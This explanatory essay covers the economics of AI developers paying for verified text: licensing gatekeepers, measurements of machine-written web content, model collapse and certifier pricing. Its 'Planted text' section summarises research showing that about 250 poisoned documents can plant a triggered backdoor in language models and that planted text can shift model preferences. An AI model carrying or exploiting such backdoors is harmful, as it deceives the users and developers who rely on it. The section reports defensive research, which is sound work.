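# Who profits if AI developers must buy trustworthy text: certifiers, licences and competition

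## What is a gatekeeper of verified text?

A language model is a program that writes by predicting the next fragment of a word, over and over. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models from enormous collections of text, and they paid nobody for most of it, especially public web pages. Any company or group that trains such a model is a developer. Developers have relied on being able to reach web pages and sort the good ones from the bad, and machine-written and manipulated pages make the sorting harder. If such pages keep spreading, developers may come to depend on verified text, which is text whose origin or quality an identifiable person or organization vouches for. A gatekeeper is a party whose permission, certificate or technical access a developer needs to get that text.

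### How a model uses text

In training, software runs a passage through the model, compares each word the model predicts with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions slightly better. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They can delete the passage afterwards, but its effect stays in the parameters. Grounding does not change the parameters. Each time a user asks a question, the system fetches relevant pages and places their text beside the question, and the model writes an answer using both.

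The law firm McGuireWoods, summarizing the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), makes the same distinction and notes that a model can retain protected passages from its training. Google told the UK Parliament that a setting called Google-Extended lets publishers keep their pages out of both grounding and future training for its Gemini products and still appear in Google Search.

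Training and grounding also create different kinds of demand. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes a first stage of training that runs mostly on large public collections, where volume matters, and a later stage for which developers pay premium prices for curated sets. Grounding needs current, relevant text each time a user asks a question. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Courtney Radsch, a media researcher at the Open Markets Institute, objects to selling grounding rights on their own. Radsch argues that the model that writes the answer would be useless without the publishers' text it trained on, so a publisher who charges only for grounding gives the training rights away. Models do depend on that text, but they train on nearly everybody's, which makes it very hard to establish what any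 one publisher contributed.

### Why the web was nearly free

Early AI developers could treat the open web as nearly free because site owners had for decades admitted search engines' crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and copy them. In return, the search engines sent readers to the sites. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of the network company Cloudflare, describes that exchange as the economic model of the open web. Crawlers gathering text for a model could use the same access. A developer who did not want to run a crawler could download Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count among the commons that hold down prices in the commercial data market.

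In the United States, developers could also argue that fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, covered training. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reports that Anthropic relied on this argument for years while competitors paid, and that by early November 2026 it had only just made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, retells the developers' own explanation for the early years, which is that they were so absorbed in building models that nobody gave much thought to the raw material. That may well be how it felt to the engineers, but it is also a convenient explanation for companies defending copyright suits.

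Website owners now have less to gain from leaving their pages open, because crawlers that collect training text send no readers back. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. But brokers such as Exa still crawl the web and resell it at about $1 for 1,000 full pages, according to Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*. Anyone who wants to charge much more than that has to offer something the brokers' pages lack.

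### When reading a page is not enough

A gatekeeper of text might control verification. Suppose a reporter sits through a school-board meeting and writes a report of it, and a program makes up another report of the same meeting. Both are fluent, name the board members and give a vote count, so a filter that judges pages by their wording can't tell which one is real. An AI developer could compare the reports with other sources, but for a small town there may not be any.

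If buyers usually could not judge a page by reading it, they would have to pay someone to vouch for it, or pay for permission to take it from a source they trust. Developers are not in that position. They still train mostly on text that nobody has vouched for, and when they do pay, the fee buys several things at once, including permission, steady delivery and a lower risk of lawsuits. Today's prices are therefore weak evidence of what buyers would pay for verification alone.

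Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe an older problem that is easy to confuse with this one, the "verification paradox". A buyer cannot judge data without examining it, but a buyer who can examine digital data can also copy it, so sellers are reluctant to show what they have. Examining the data would answer the buyer's question in their case, but no amount of examination would do so for the two school-board reports. Only evidence from outside the text helps there, such as who wrote it and how it reached the buyer.

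### One story, five gatekeepers

Radsch's Brookings commentary describes a small-town reporter who finishes a story about the local school board at night. By morning an AI system has crawled it and turned its facts into an answer, and no reader has come back to the newspaper's site. For example, a weekly newspaper might publish the news that the board has voted to close an elementary school.

The weekly's publisher owns the archive and the copyright in it. An owner controls legal permission to use the text and grants it through a licence, a contract that sets the terms of use. The publisher might charge a developer $500 to ground answers in the weekly's stories for a year, and forbid training on them. Owners can also block crawlers. People Inc., which publishes *People* and Investopedia, sees tens of thousands of distinct bots a day and admits 38 of them, its chief innovation officer told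 Pachal. But copyright protects only the reporter's sentences, so anyone can restate the fact that the school is closing.

A parent mentions the vote on Reddit, and forty neighbours argue about bus routes. Reddit employs none of these people, but its terms of service allow it to license what they write. Reddit is an aggregator, a firm that holds many people's writing and licenses it in bulk. The academic publisher Wiley does much the same with researchers' articles. An aggregator saves AI developers from signing thousands of small contracts, and it decides who gets the whole collection and on what terms. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that market power in AI increasingly comes from setting such terms, more than from holding data, and cites Reddit's sale of its live feed to Google and OpenAI.

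A network firm may stand between the weekly's server and any crawler. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, by the company's own count, and Cloudflare can refuse a crawler's request outright. A site owner acting alone can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers should leave alone, but operators can ignore it. The owner can also refuse crawlers on the site's own server or put pages behind a login, but must then recognize the crawlers without help. Pachal reports that a single trial account at the Financial Times tried to reach about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an option, available since September 2026, that lets customers refuse training and stay visible in search. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026), the setting blocks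 the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It admits the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, which each use a single crawler for search and training, and publishes a request that they not train on the pages. If the weekly's publisher chooses this setting, the first four developers' training crawlers cannot fetch the school-board story, but any crawlers they run for search, or to fetch a page for a user, fall under separate controls and may still get in. Google, Apple and Microsoft receive the story along with the request, which Microsoft plans to honour only from early 2027.

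A marketplace connects text owners with developers and keeps part of the payment. It controls the introduction and usually the record of who used what. TollBit, whose software runs on more than 7,000 publisher sites by its own count, directs bots to a gate where they pay the site's price or leave. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) introduced a pilot marketplace in which publishers set the terms, developers license text for grounding, and payment depends on use. Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective version, the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for text used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

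Under payment by use, the weekly earns money only when an AI assistant draws on its story. If a resident asks whether the school will reopen in the fall, and the assistant fetches the story but leaves it out of the answer, the weekly earns nothing. Pachal cites research by the company AirOps in which only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved reached its final answers.

Nobody has yet checked whether the reporter was in the room. That would be the job of a certifier, which inspects text or its source and reports the result. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point to grain, where buyers and sellers quarrelled over quality until official grades and standard contracts let people trade wheat they had never seen. They say comparable standards for data are still only proposals. Text is somewhat harder to certify than grain. Two inspectors should give the same sack of wheat the same grade because they can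 examine its quality directly. A certifier can't tell from the sentences of the school-board story whether it is true, so it would have to look at the newsroom and check whether the reporter exists, whether the board's minutes agree with the story, and whether the editor corrects mistakes. A certifier holds no copyright and blocks no crawlers, so it becomes a gatekeeper only if buyers start refusing text without its certificate.

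Most of this path is hypothetical for a real weekly. According to Radsch, local newspapers are effectively absent from the licensing market. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, finds that direct deals, which let the owner keep the full fee, go mostly to the largest groups. Some companies also fill more than one of the five roles. Cloudflare runs a payment scheme on top of its network, and Microsoft operates a marketplace while using licensed text in its own assistant, Copilot.

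### What a high price can mean

Text is nonrival, which means that many parties can use it at once without using it up. A bushel of wheat can be ground only once, but the school-board story is still whole after ten developers have trained on it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the story's value to each developer may shrink as others get it, which is why exclusive access costs more.

The most a developer should pay for the story depends on its marginal value, which is how much the story improves the model when added to the sources it already has. For training, that value is close to zero, because the story might run to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with roughly 15 trillion tokens of public internet text, or one part in 15 billion. For answering a question about that particular school, the story may be worth more than the rest of the web together.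 If the developer already has the board's minutes, however, the story adds only the parents' objections.

If sellers competed freely, the price of a copy would drift towards the cost of supplying one more buyer, which for a web page is a tiny fraction of a cent. A higher price can reflect the cost of writing or the seller's market power. Suppose the reporter's time and travel cost $300 and only five developers will pay for the story. Each has to pay $60 or the story does not get written. But if no other reporter attended the event, the publisher might charge each developer $200. It would then collect $1,000, of which $700 is rent, meaning payment above what is needed to bring the good to market.

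These explanations overlap. The publisher cannot collect even the $60 without some power to refuse access, since a developer who can take the page for nothing has little reason to pay. That power therefore doesn't prove that the publisher is collecting rent. A better test compares what all buyers pay with the cost of the work, and the result can change over time. If subscribers already cover the $300 cost, the developers' whole $1,000 is rent. If chatbot answers then draw readers away until subscriptions bring in only $100, $200 of the developers' money becomes necessary to keep the reporter at work.

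The cost of writing is a weaker justification for charging fees on archives, because that text already exists, although the prospect of fees may affect what people write next. Nor does it justify the share taken by a network firm or a marketplace, which wrote none of the text and has only its own, different costs to recover.

If developers came to need verified text, how much that mattered would depend on the answers to four questions. Would the rent go to the people who write, the firms that own or aggregate their work, or the intermediaries between them and the developers? How few suppliers would there be, given that a single forum has far more power over price than any one of thousands of competing weeklies? Could smaller developers still compete, when a fee that Google would hardly notice might use up a start-up's entire data budget? And whose views would models learn, if the text on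 sale came mainly from large national publishers and left out the local, indigenous and non-English outlets that Radsch finds missing from the market today?

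## How much of the web's text can still be trusted?

All four questions rest on the premise that developers can no longer rely on ordinary web pages. How far this is true depends on which fault the pages are supposed to have, and people tend to lump three together as "AI slop". Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person or a program wrote a text. A text may be wrong or empty, whoever wrote it. Or someone may have planted a text to change models' output.

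The school-board story could have any of these faults without the others. The weekly's reporter might have a chatbot write the story from her notes, then check the draft against the minutes before printing it, so that the story is machine-written but true. A parent who misheard the vote might write a blog post without AI and get it wrong. A property company that wants the building might publish many pages about the school's leaking roof, all of them accurate, in the hope that future models will call the closure sensible. A certificate of human authorship would exclude the reporter's story even though it is accurate, and would admit the parent's mistaken post.

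### Machine-written text need not be false

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, surveyed American adults, and about three quarters agreed that they were seeing more false information as AI content spread. To test this, the researchers sampled newly archived websites for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, used a model to extract factual claims from the pages, and paid 50 people to check them. If machine-written text were less accurate, months with more of it should have had more refuted claims, but the correlation was −0.19, slightly in the opposite direction and well within chance. Machine-written pages were, however, 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment.

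This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Thirty-three monthly data points are few enough that a modest effect could go undetected, and the error rate counted only claims that the fact-checkers could refute. If one of them had looked up the invented report of the school-board meeting, there would have been no other coverage to consult. The right verdict would have been "not enough evidence", and the report would not have counted as an error. So the error rate would leave out the fabrications that a developer has most trouble catching.

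### Counting machine-written pages

Few pages disclose how their authors wrote them, so researchers rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model produced a passage. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Others measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, since model output tends to be more predictable than human prose.

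For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots through Open Pangram, a free detector trained on labelled examples. It flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged 35%. In samples from 2026, it flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, and around 1% on .edu and .gov.

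*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. Its sample, also from Common Crawl, contains 55,400 English articles dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors and classified an article as AI-generated when most of its text was. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and about 50% in early 2025, and it has hardly changed since. Dolezal and colleagues instead took one page per website from the Internet Archive and ran a commercial version of Pangram on each page's longest paragraph. They classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

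Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Pew's 10% covers the whole English web as it stood in July 2026, including pages too old for a chatbot to have written, whereas Graphite and Dolezal's team looked only at new material. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages has 200 replaced at random every year, and half of the new pages are machine-written, the machine-written share is 10% after one year, 18% after two and about 24% after three. It keeps rising towards half even though the mix of new pages stays the same.

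The teams also differed on what to count as AI text. An article that a person wrote and a chatbot polished counts in Dolezal's figure but may not count in Graphite's. Dolezal's team took one page per website, so a site with 50,000 generated pages counts no more than a personal blog.

Missing dates make the figures for new text less reliable. Pew Research Center reports that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. That leaves at most 1,500 dated pages in the July snapshot, and the 35% figure is based only on those published after ChatGPT's release. Dated pages also aren't a random sample, because blogging software stamps a date on every post, while a dentist's page of opening hours usually has none. Graphite's sample has the same limit because it includes only dated articles. Dolezal's team avoided this problem by using the day the Internet Archive first saved a page,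 but a page may be years old by then, which would lower their estimate.

Detectors also mistake human writing for machine writing. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages in Pew's sample from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written, and Graphite's three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of older articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) shows that even error rates this low matter when machine-written sites are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sites are machine-written, and a detector catches all 50 but also flags 1% of the other 950. It wrongly flags nine or ten human sites, about one in six of all the sites it flags. He and Govindan reduced their own rate of false flags to 0.12% by judging each site by 15 pages instead of one. Using this method, they found that 20.9% of the sites in Common Crawl between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written.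 They call this a lower bound because inexpensive detectors miss text from the newest models. One of the human sites they wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, whose verses appear so often in training data that their wording is highly predictable to models.

The largest count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in all languages. It estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The paper corrects for human text wrongly flagged as AI, using pages from before 2022, and for AI text that was missed, using labelled machine writing.

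That 33% is far above Pew's 10%, though both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, a month apart. Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors closes only a little of the gap. The correction subtracts the false-flag rate from the flagged share, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. With 10% flagged, 1% false flags and the 72% catch rate that Visokay's team measured on machine-written English, the result is 0.09 / 0.71, or about 13%. More of the gap probably comes from the text each team gave the detector. Pew's researchers used the whole body text of each page, which in Common Crawl's text files usually includes menus and footers. Visokay's team removed those and dropped any page with fewer than 500 characters left, about four in ten. Even if people had written every dropped page, 33% of the remainder would be 19% of the whole, still above 13%. The share for English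 pages is therefore best taken as a range, from the low teens to a third.

The teams also disagree about the trend. Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has stopped rising, while Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share of all pages is rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The difference between counting new pages and counting all pages can't fully explain this. If half of new pages are machine-written every year, the share in the 1,000-page web rises more slowly each year, by 10 points, then 8, then 6. Machine-written text must therefore be spreading through pages that Graphite does not count, perhaps product pages and business sites, or old pages that their owners have rewritten.

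### Model collapse

Even if machine-written pages are about as accurate as others, developers may have reason to care who wrote them. The best-known reason is model collapse, the decline of models when each generation is trained on the output of the one before. Rare subjects drop out of the text, while common ones survive. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 of the original text mentions a rare disease, and that a model which has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model trains on text without the disease, and no later generation can recover it.

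*Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the well-known 2024 experiments in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on model output made rare events vanish and narrowed what the models produced. Theorists later proved that even 0.1% of synthetic text, or text written by a model, can stop a model from improving as its training collection grows.

Much depends on whether the synthetic text replaces the human text or joins it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacement leads to decline in a simplified case where the data follow a bell curve. It measures the distance between the model's distribution and the true one on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After T generations, the expected distance is at least

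1 − exp(−T²d / 128πn),

where d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n the smallest sample that any generation trains on. If n equals d, this floor is 0.22 after ten generations and 0.63 after twenty. If the sample is 1,000 times larger, it is about 0.001 after twenty. The decline is certain in the end, but the theorem puts little pressure on a developer with an enormous sample, and keeping even 1% of real data changes the picture qualitatively.

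The findings that 0.1% of synthetic text can harm a model and that 1% of real text can rescue one are compatible, because researchers define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model that has stopped improving may have collapsed even if it isn't getting worse. Adding human text guards against runaway decline, but it doesn't make the synthetic text equivalent to human text.

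A 2026 medical experiment, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, fits this reading. It tested a mixture of 25% real and 75% synthetic data. Filtering out the poorer synthetic images raised image quality in the fourth generation by 40%, close to the result with 50% real data and no filtering. Clinical notes improved much less. After filtering, the text model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still about five times higher on real notes than on synthetic ones.

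Developers also train on synthetic text deliberately, for example when they teach a small model from a larger one's answers, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that uses only synthetic text. This is less risky than it sounds, because developers who generate text know where it came from and can check it before use. They don't know the origin of text crawled from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) objects that keeping real text in the mix requires being able to tell it from synthetic text. The date is enough to identify real text collected before 2022, but for text published this week developers must again rely on detectors.

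Dolezal and colleagues add that the damage may be limited to the first stage of training, because later stages mostly use newly made data. They also say it is unclear whether decline still occurs when the synthetic text comes from many different models, as it does on the web.

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises a further worry in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Models are good because people wrote down what they knew without AI, and if people stop, nothing replaces that supply. An archive from 2021 can protect a model's vocabulary, but it doesn't cover later events, such as last night's school board vote.

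### Planted text

Planted text may work in far smaller amounts than model collapse requires. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) report that as few as 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The number was the same for a model of 600 million parameters and for one of 13 billion, which trained on more than 20 times as much data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training collection, which would make large models safer because their collections are so big. Anthropic, which took part in the work, stresses that these were simple, low-stakes behaviours. It is unclear whether the result extends to a subtle change of opinion.

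Planted text also seems able to shift a model's opinions, though at higher doses. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes work in which planted text made up 0.1% of the training data and its effects outlasted the later training meant to make models helpful and safe. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models kept less of it. After later training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. But the 2025 paper also cites a test in which a much larger model picked up hidden behaviour more easily than a small one. The evidence on size is therefore mixed, and all of these models are small by the standards of the leading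 developers.

Some planted text is already in the collections that developers use. A few website owners who object to AI run tools that feed crawlers junk or deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found output from such tools in 564 documents in Common Crawl and in one page of FineWeb, a public training collection made from Common Crawl. That is a tiny share of billions of pages, but the 250-document result is a reason not to judge planted text by its share.

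### What filters catch

Developers process web crawls before training on them. They usually start by extracting each page's main text and identifying its language. They then apply rules to discard pages that look like rubbish, for example because they repeat themselves or contain too few ordinary words, and remove near-duplicates. Many developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good text.

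All of these steps check form. Zhang and colleagues ran code from a source of deliberate errors through a public filtering sequence. Two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Graf and colleagues found a similarly small gap in prose. The filters of an open collection removed about 94% of the planted text that reached them, but also about 93% of ordinary text of the same kind.

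Quality classifiers can even favour machine writing. *Gaperon* (2025) examines one used to select training text for OLMo 2, an open model. Its training examples of good text were popular explanations from a Reddit forum and instructions written by a language model. The classifiers that gave the best results for a given amount of data also tended to rank pages resembling test questions higher. Training on those pages can inflate a model's test scores, because the model has already practised on similar questions.

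A developer could run an AI detector first in the sequence, but it would discard some kinds of human text more than others. On pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages that Visokay's team sampled and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Outside English, it missed nearly two thirds of the machine-written text. The commercial version did much better but charges by the word. Even a good detector can't settle an individual dispute. In October 2026, the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review days after awarding the prize, because a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

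### How far the premise holds

No filter can reliably determine who wrote a given page or whether it is true, but developers rarely need to know this for every page because machine-written text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, about 12% of pages in the top group contained AI text, against 27% in the bottom one, and the two least-linked groups accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth since 2021. Favouring well-linked sites is therefore a free but crude form of verification, and it still lets some AI text through. Graphite maintains that AI articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT, but He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025, and for about two thirds of them the top 20 results included at least one mostly machine-written site.

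That shortcut hurts small sites, including those of local organizations and family businesses, and personal pages. A publisher's name also doesn't guarantee a human author. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles in 1,500 American newspapers from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets. A developer who licenses text from such a newspaper gets permission to use it, and an editor is accountable for its errors, but the text may not have been written by a person.

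The open web is still adequate for general knowledge that thousands of pages repeat. Correct pages tend to outweigh one page's errors, filters remove most of the rubbish, and nobody has yet shown that the average page has become less accurate. The premise is much stronger for text that, like the school-board story, is recent, hard to confirm elsewhere and published on a site with few links. It is strongest where someone gains by misleading a model, since a filter based on form will let through well-written falsehoods. Demand for verification, if it comes, should start with those kinds of text, well before developers need anyone to vouch for the whole web.

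## How can text be certified, and what can a certifier charge?

A developer could seek several kinds of guarantee for the school-board story. The newspaper's software could sign the story, somebody could check the reporter's identity or how the newsroom works, or the publisher could stake its reputation or money on the story. These guarantees cover different things, and most of them don't establish whether the board voted to close the school.

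### What each guarantee proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains a standard for signed records of origin, which it calls Content Credentials. When the weekly's publishing software signs the story, it lists statements about what happened to the text, such as "created" or "edited", and adds a fingerprint, a short code that depends on every character. It then adds a digital signature covering both. If anyone changes a word later, the fingerprint no longer matches the text. The signer needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a website needs one before browsers treat it as secure.

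If all the checks pass, the developer knows that a recognized signer signed exactly this text. A trusted time stamp also shows that the text existed by a certain date. But C2PA (2025) says that Content Credentials do not judge whether the recorded history is true. A property company could sign its pages about the school's leaking roof and pass every check. A valid signature also doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because the newsroom's editing software will sign a chatbot's draft if the reporter pastes it in.

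Plain text is also awkward to sign because, unlike a photo file, it has no room for a hidden record. C2PA's earlier guidance listed text among the formats that could not carry one. The standard now encodes the record in invisible characters that Unicode, the international system for encoding text, provides for choosing between visual forms of a character. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, point out that this breaks Unicode's own rules. The Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the scheme's fragility and security in January 2026, and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. Extracting the main text from a page also invalidates the signature, so developers would have to check signatures before doing anything else.

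A developer can get a similar proof of origin without the publisher's help by using what cryptographers call an oracle, a tool that can prove that a program fetched its data from a particular website. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a given site but not that it is raining in New York (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

The signature in a C2PA record usually comes from the maker of the camera or software, so it may not name an author. A draft standard, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets a person prove control of a digital identity and add it to the record together with a role. This gives the developer someone to hold responsible and makes it harder for one operator to pose as 500 local reporters. It can't show that the named person wrote the words, since a reporter can sign text written by a chatbot.

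To find that out, a certifier has to look at the writing process, or at the notes, recordings and drafts it leaves behind. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that better models make finished texts harder to tell apart but need not weaken checks that rely on records of the process. Detectors, with the errors already described, look only at the finished text. Other industries already use process audits. *Certification Design with Common Values* notes that the four largest accounting firms certify companies against ISO 9001, a standard for quality management. An audit is good evidence about the stories the inspector examined and weaker evidence about the rest, since a newsroom that knows when the inspector is coming can take more care that day.

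A developer can check a publisher's reputation for free. A good reputation doesn't prove that any one story is true, but a publisher with readers to lose has a reason to get things right, as long as somebody notices its mistakes. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim expect reputation and warranties to work poorly for goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, and training text is close to an extreme case. A developer who trains on billions of pages will probably never learn that one of them gave the wrong vote count. The parents in the town will notice and ring the editor, and the developer benefits from their complaints for as long as the newspaper has local readers.

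In a contractual warranty, the publisher promises, for example, that a named reporter attended every meeting in the archive, and agrees to pay compensation if that is false. A publisher who knows that half the archive is invented will hesitate to sign, so willingness to sign is evidence that the archive is genuine. Penalties can change behaviour. Cao describes how American courts sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs containing citations invented by AI, after which lawyers began to check such briefs before filing them. But a warranty is worth no more than the publisher can pay. A weekly newspaper that charges $500 a year can't insure a developer against a large loss, and the developer still has to discover the breach.

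### Why buyers might pay for a guarantee

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof gave the standard account of what goes wrong in markets without guarantees of quality. When sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, buyers will pay only for average quality, which is too little for the best sellers. When those sellers leave, average quality falls, buyers offer less, and the next-best sellers leave too. Economists call this adverse selection.

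Suppose ten sites each offer a developer one local story. Six are genuine and worth $100 each, and four are inventions worth nothing. The genuine stories cost $70, $58, $52, $45, $35 and $25 to report, so each is worth more than it costs. The developer can't tell which stories are genuine, so it offers the average value, $60, for each. The publisher of the $70 story can't cover its costs and leaves, which cuts the average to about $56. The publisher of the $58 story then leaves, which cuts the average to $50, and so on until only the inventions remain.

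As long as its subscribers cover the cost of reporting, a real weekly newspaper can profitably sell developers a copy of its text at almost any price. Adverse selection therefore mainly threatens text that people write for developers, along with newspapers that are losing subscribers.

The developer could also check the stories itself. In Cao's model, checking pays when its reliability, multiplied by the difference in value between good and bad text, exceeds its cost. Suppose a call to the board's clerk costs $5 of staff time and shows whether a story is true nine times in ten. If a true story is worth $100 more than an invented one, the call is worth $90, so the developer makes it. If the difference is a tenth of a cent, about what the broker Exa charges for a page, the call isn't worth making. Auditing a newsroom costs less per story, since a $5,000 audit spread over 50,000 stories comes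 to ten cents each. That is still a hundred times too much if a story is worth a tenth of a cent to one developer in training, but the audit may be worth its cost if an assistant uses the story to answer residents' questions.

Even experts skip checks that they could easily make. Cao cites a study that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, and none had caught the problem.

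For text that is not public, the buyer also runs into the verification paradox, since reading an archive to judge it means getting a copy. A proper test requires even more access, because the surest way to measure how much an archive improves a model is to train one on all of it. Sellers can offer samples, but a buyer learns little about an archive of 200,000 stories from 1,000 that the seller picked. The licence may forbid any use after the inspection, but the seller would struggle to prove a breach, and copyright does not cover the facts that the buyer has learned.

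A certifier gets around this by drawing its own random sample, reading it in confidence and reporting only the result. Computers could do part of this job. Allen and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, which are sealed hardware modules that can run a program on data, keep the data hidden and release only selected output. In principle, a developer could send a test program to the archive and receive only a score. That would work better for measuring repetition or the share of machine-written text than for checking who attended the meeting.

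### What a certifier without rivals would reveal

A certifier has information that buyers want, and it can choose how much to reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a case in which a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

As a simplified example, suppose that the quality of text is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and that quality measures what the text is worth to developers, so text below 0 makes a model worse. Only the seller knows the quality of its text, and supplying text costs nothing. Without a certificate, developers expect the average quality, which is 0, and pay nothing. But half of the text is worth using, with an average value of 0.5, so the possible gain is 0.25 per potential seller.

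Now a certifier offers to pass any text above 0 for a flat fee just under 0.5. Developers will pay 0.5 for certified text, because that is its average value, and nothing for uncertified text. Every seller whose text is above 0 makes a tiny profit by buying a certificate. These are half of all potential sellers, so the certifier earns almost the entire gain of 0.25 per potential seller.

If the certifier published exact scores, it would earn less. A seller with a score of 0.3 could sell its text for 0.3, and would not pay more than that for the certificate. At a flat fee of P, only sellers above P buy, a share of (1 − P)/2, and the certifier earns

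P(1 − P)/2,

which is highest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.125. Sellers above 0.5 keep 0.0625 per potential seller. The remaining 0.0625 goes to waste, because sellers between 0 and 0.5 cannot afford the fee and their useful text goes unsold. The pass mark earns more because it blurs the best text with the barely acceptable, so that every seller who passes will pay the same amount. The owner of the very best text is worse off, since it receives 0.5 for something worth 1 and hands nearly all of it to the certifier.

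Much of this depends on the fee being flat. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a certifier whose fee varies with the result can disclose results fully and still take the whole gain. In the example, it would charge almost 0.9 for a score of 0.9 and almost 0.3 for a score of 0.3, and again earn 0.25. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, American reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, so that they would gain nothing from awarding a better grade. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, a certifier that has to charge a flat fee earns just as much as before but tells buyers less. The model leaves out dishonest grading, which was the reformers' main worry.

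Certifiers can also create information that the seller lacks. The weekly's editor may be 80% sure of a story, and a certifier who phones the clerk would know more. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) finds that a monopoly certifier fully reveals what sellers already believe about their goods but limits new testing. In the paper's running example, sellers' confidence in their goods is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If buyers learned the true quality of everything, the average gain would be 1/2. If they learned only how confident each seller was, it would be 1/3, because unsure buyers buy cautiously. The certifier's best plan is to do no testing and collect the 1/3.

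The reason is that confident sellers gain the most from a test. If the certifier sold an informative test cheaply to doubtful sellers, confident ones would ask for the same deal, and the certifier would have to charge them less. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to gather information. For text, gathering information matters most, since a developer would learn more from the clerk than from the editor's confidence.

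### Competition, effort and bribes

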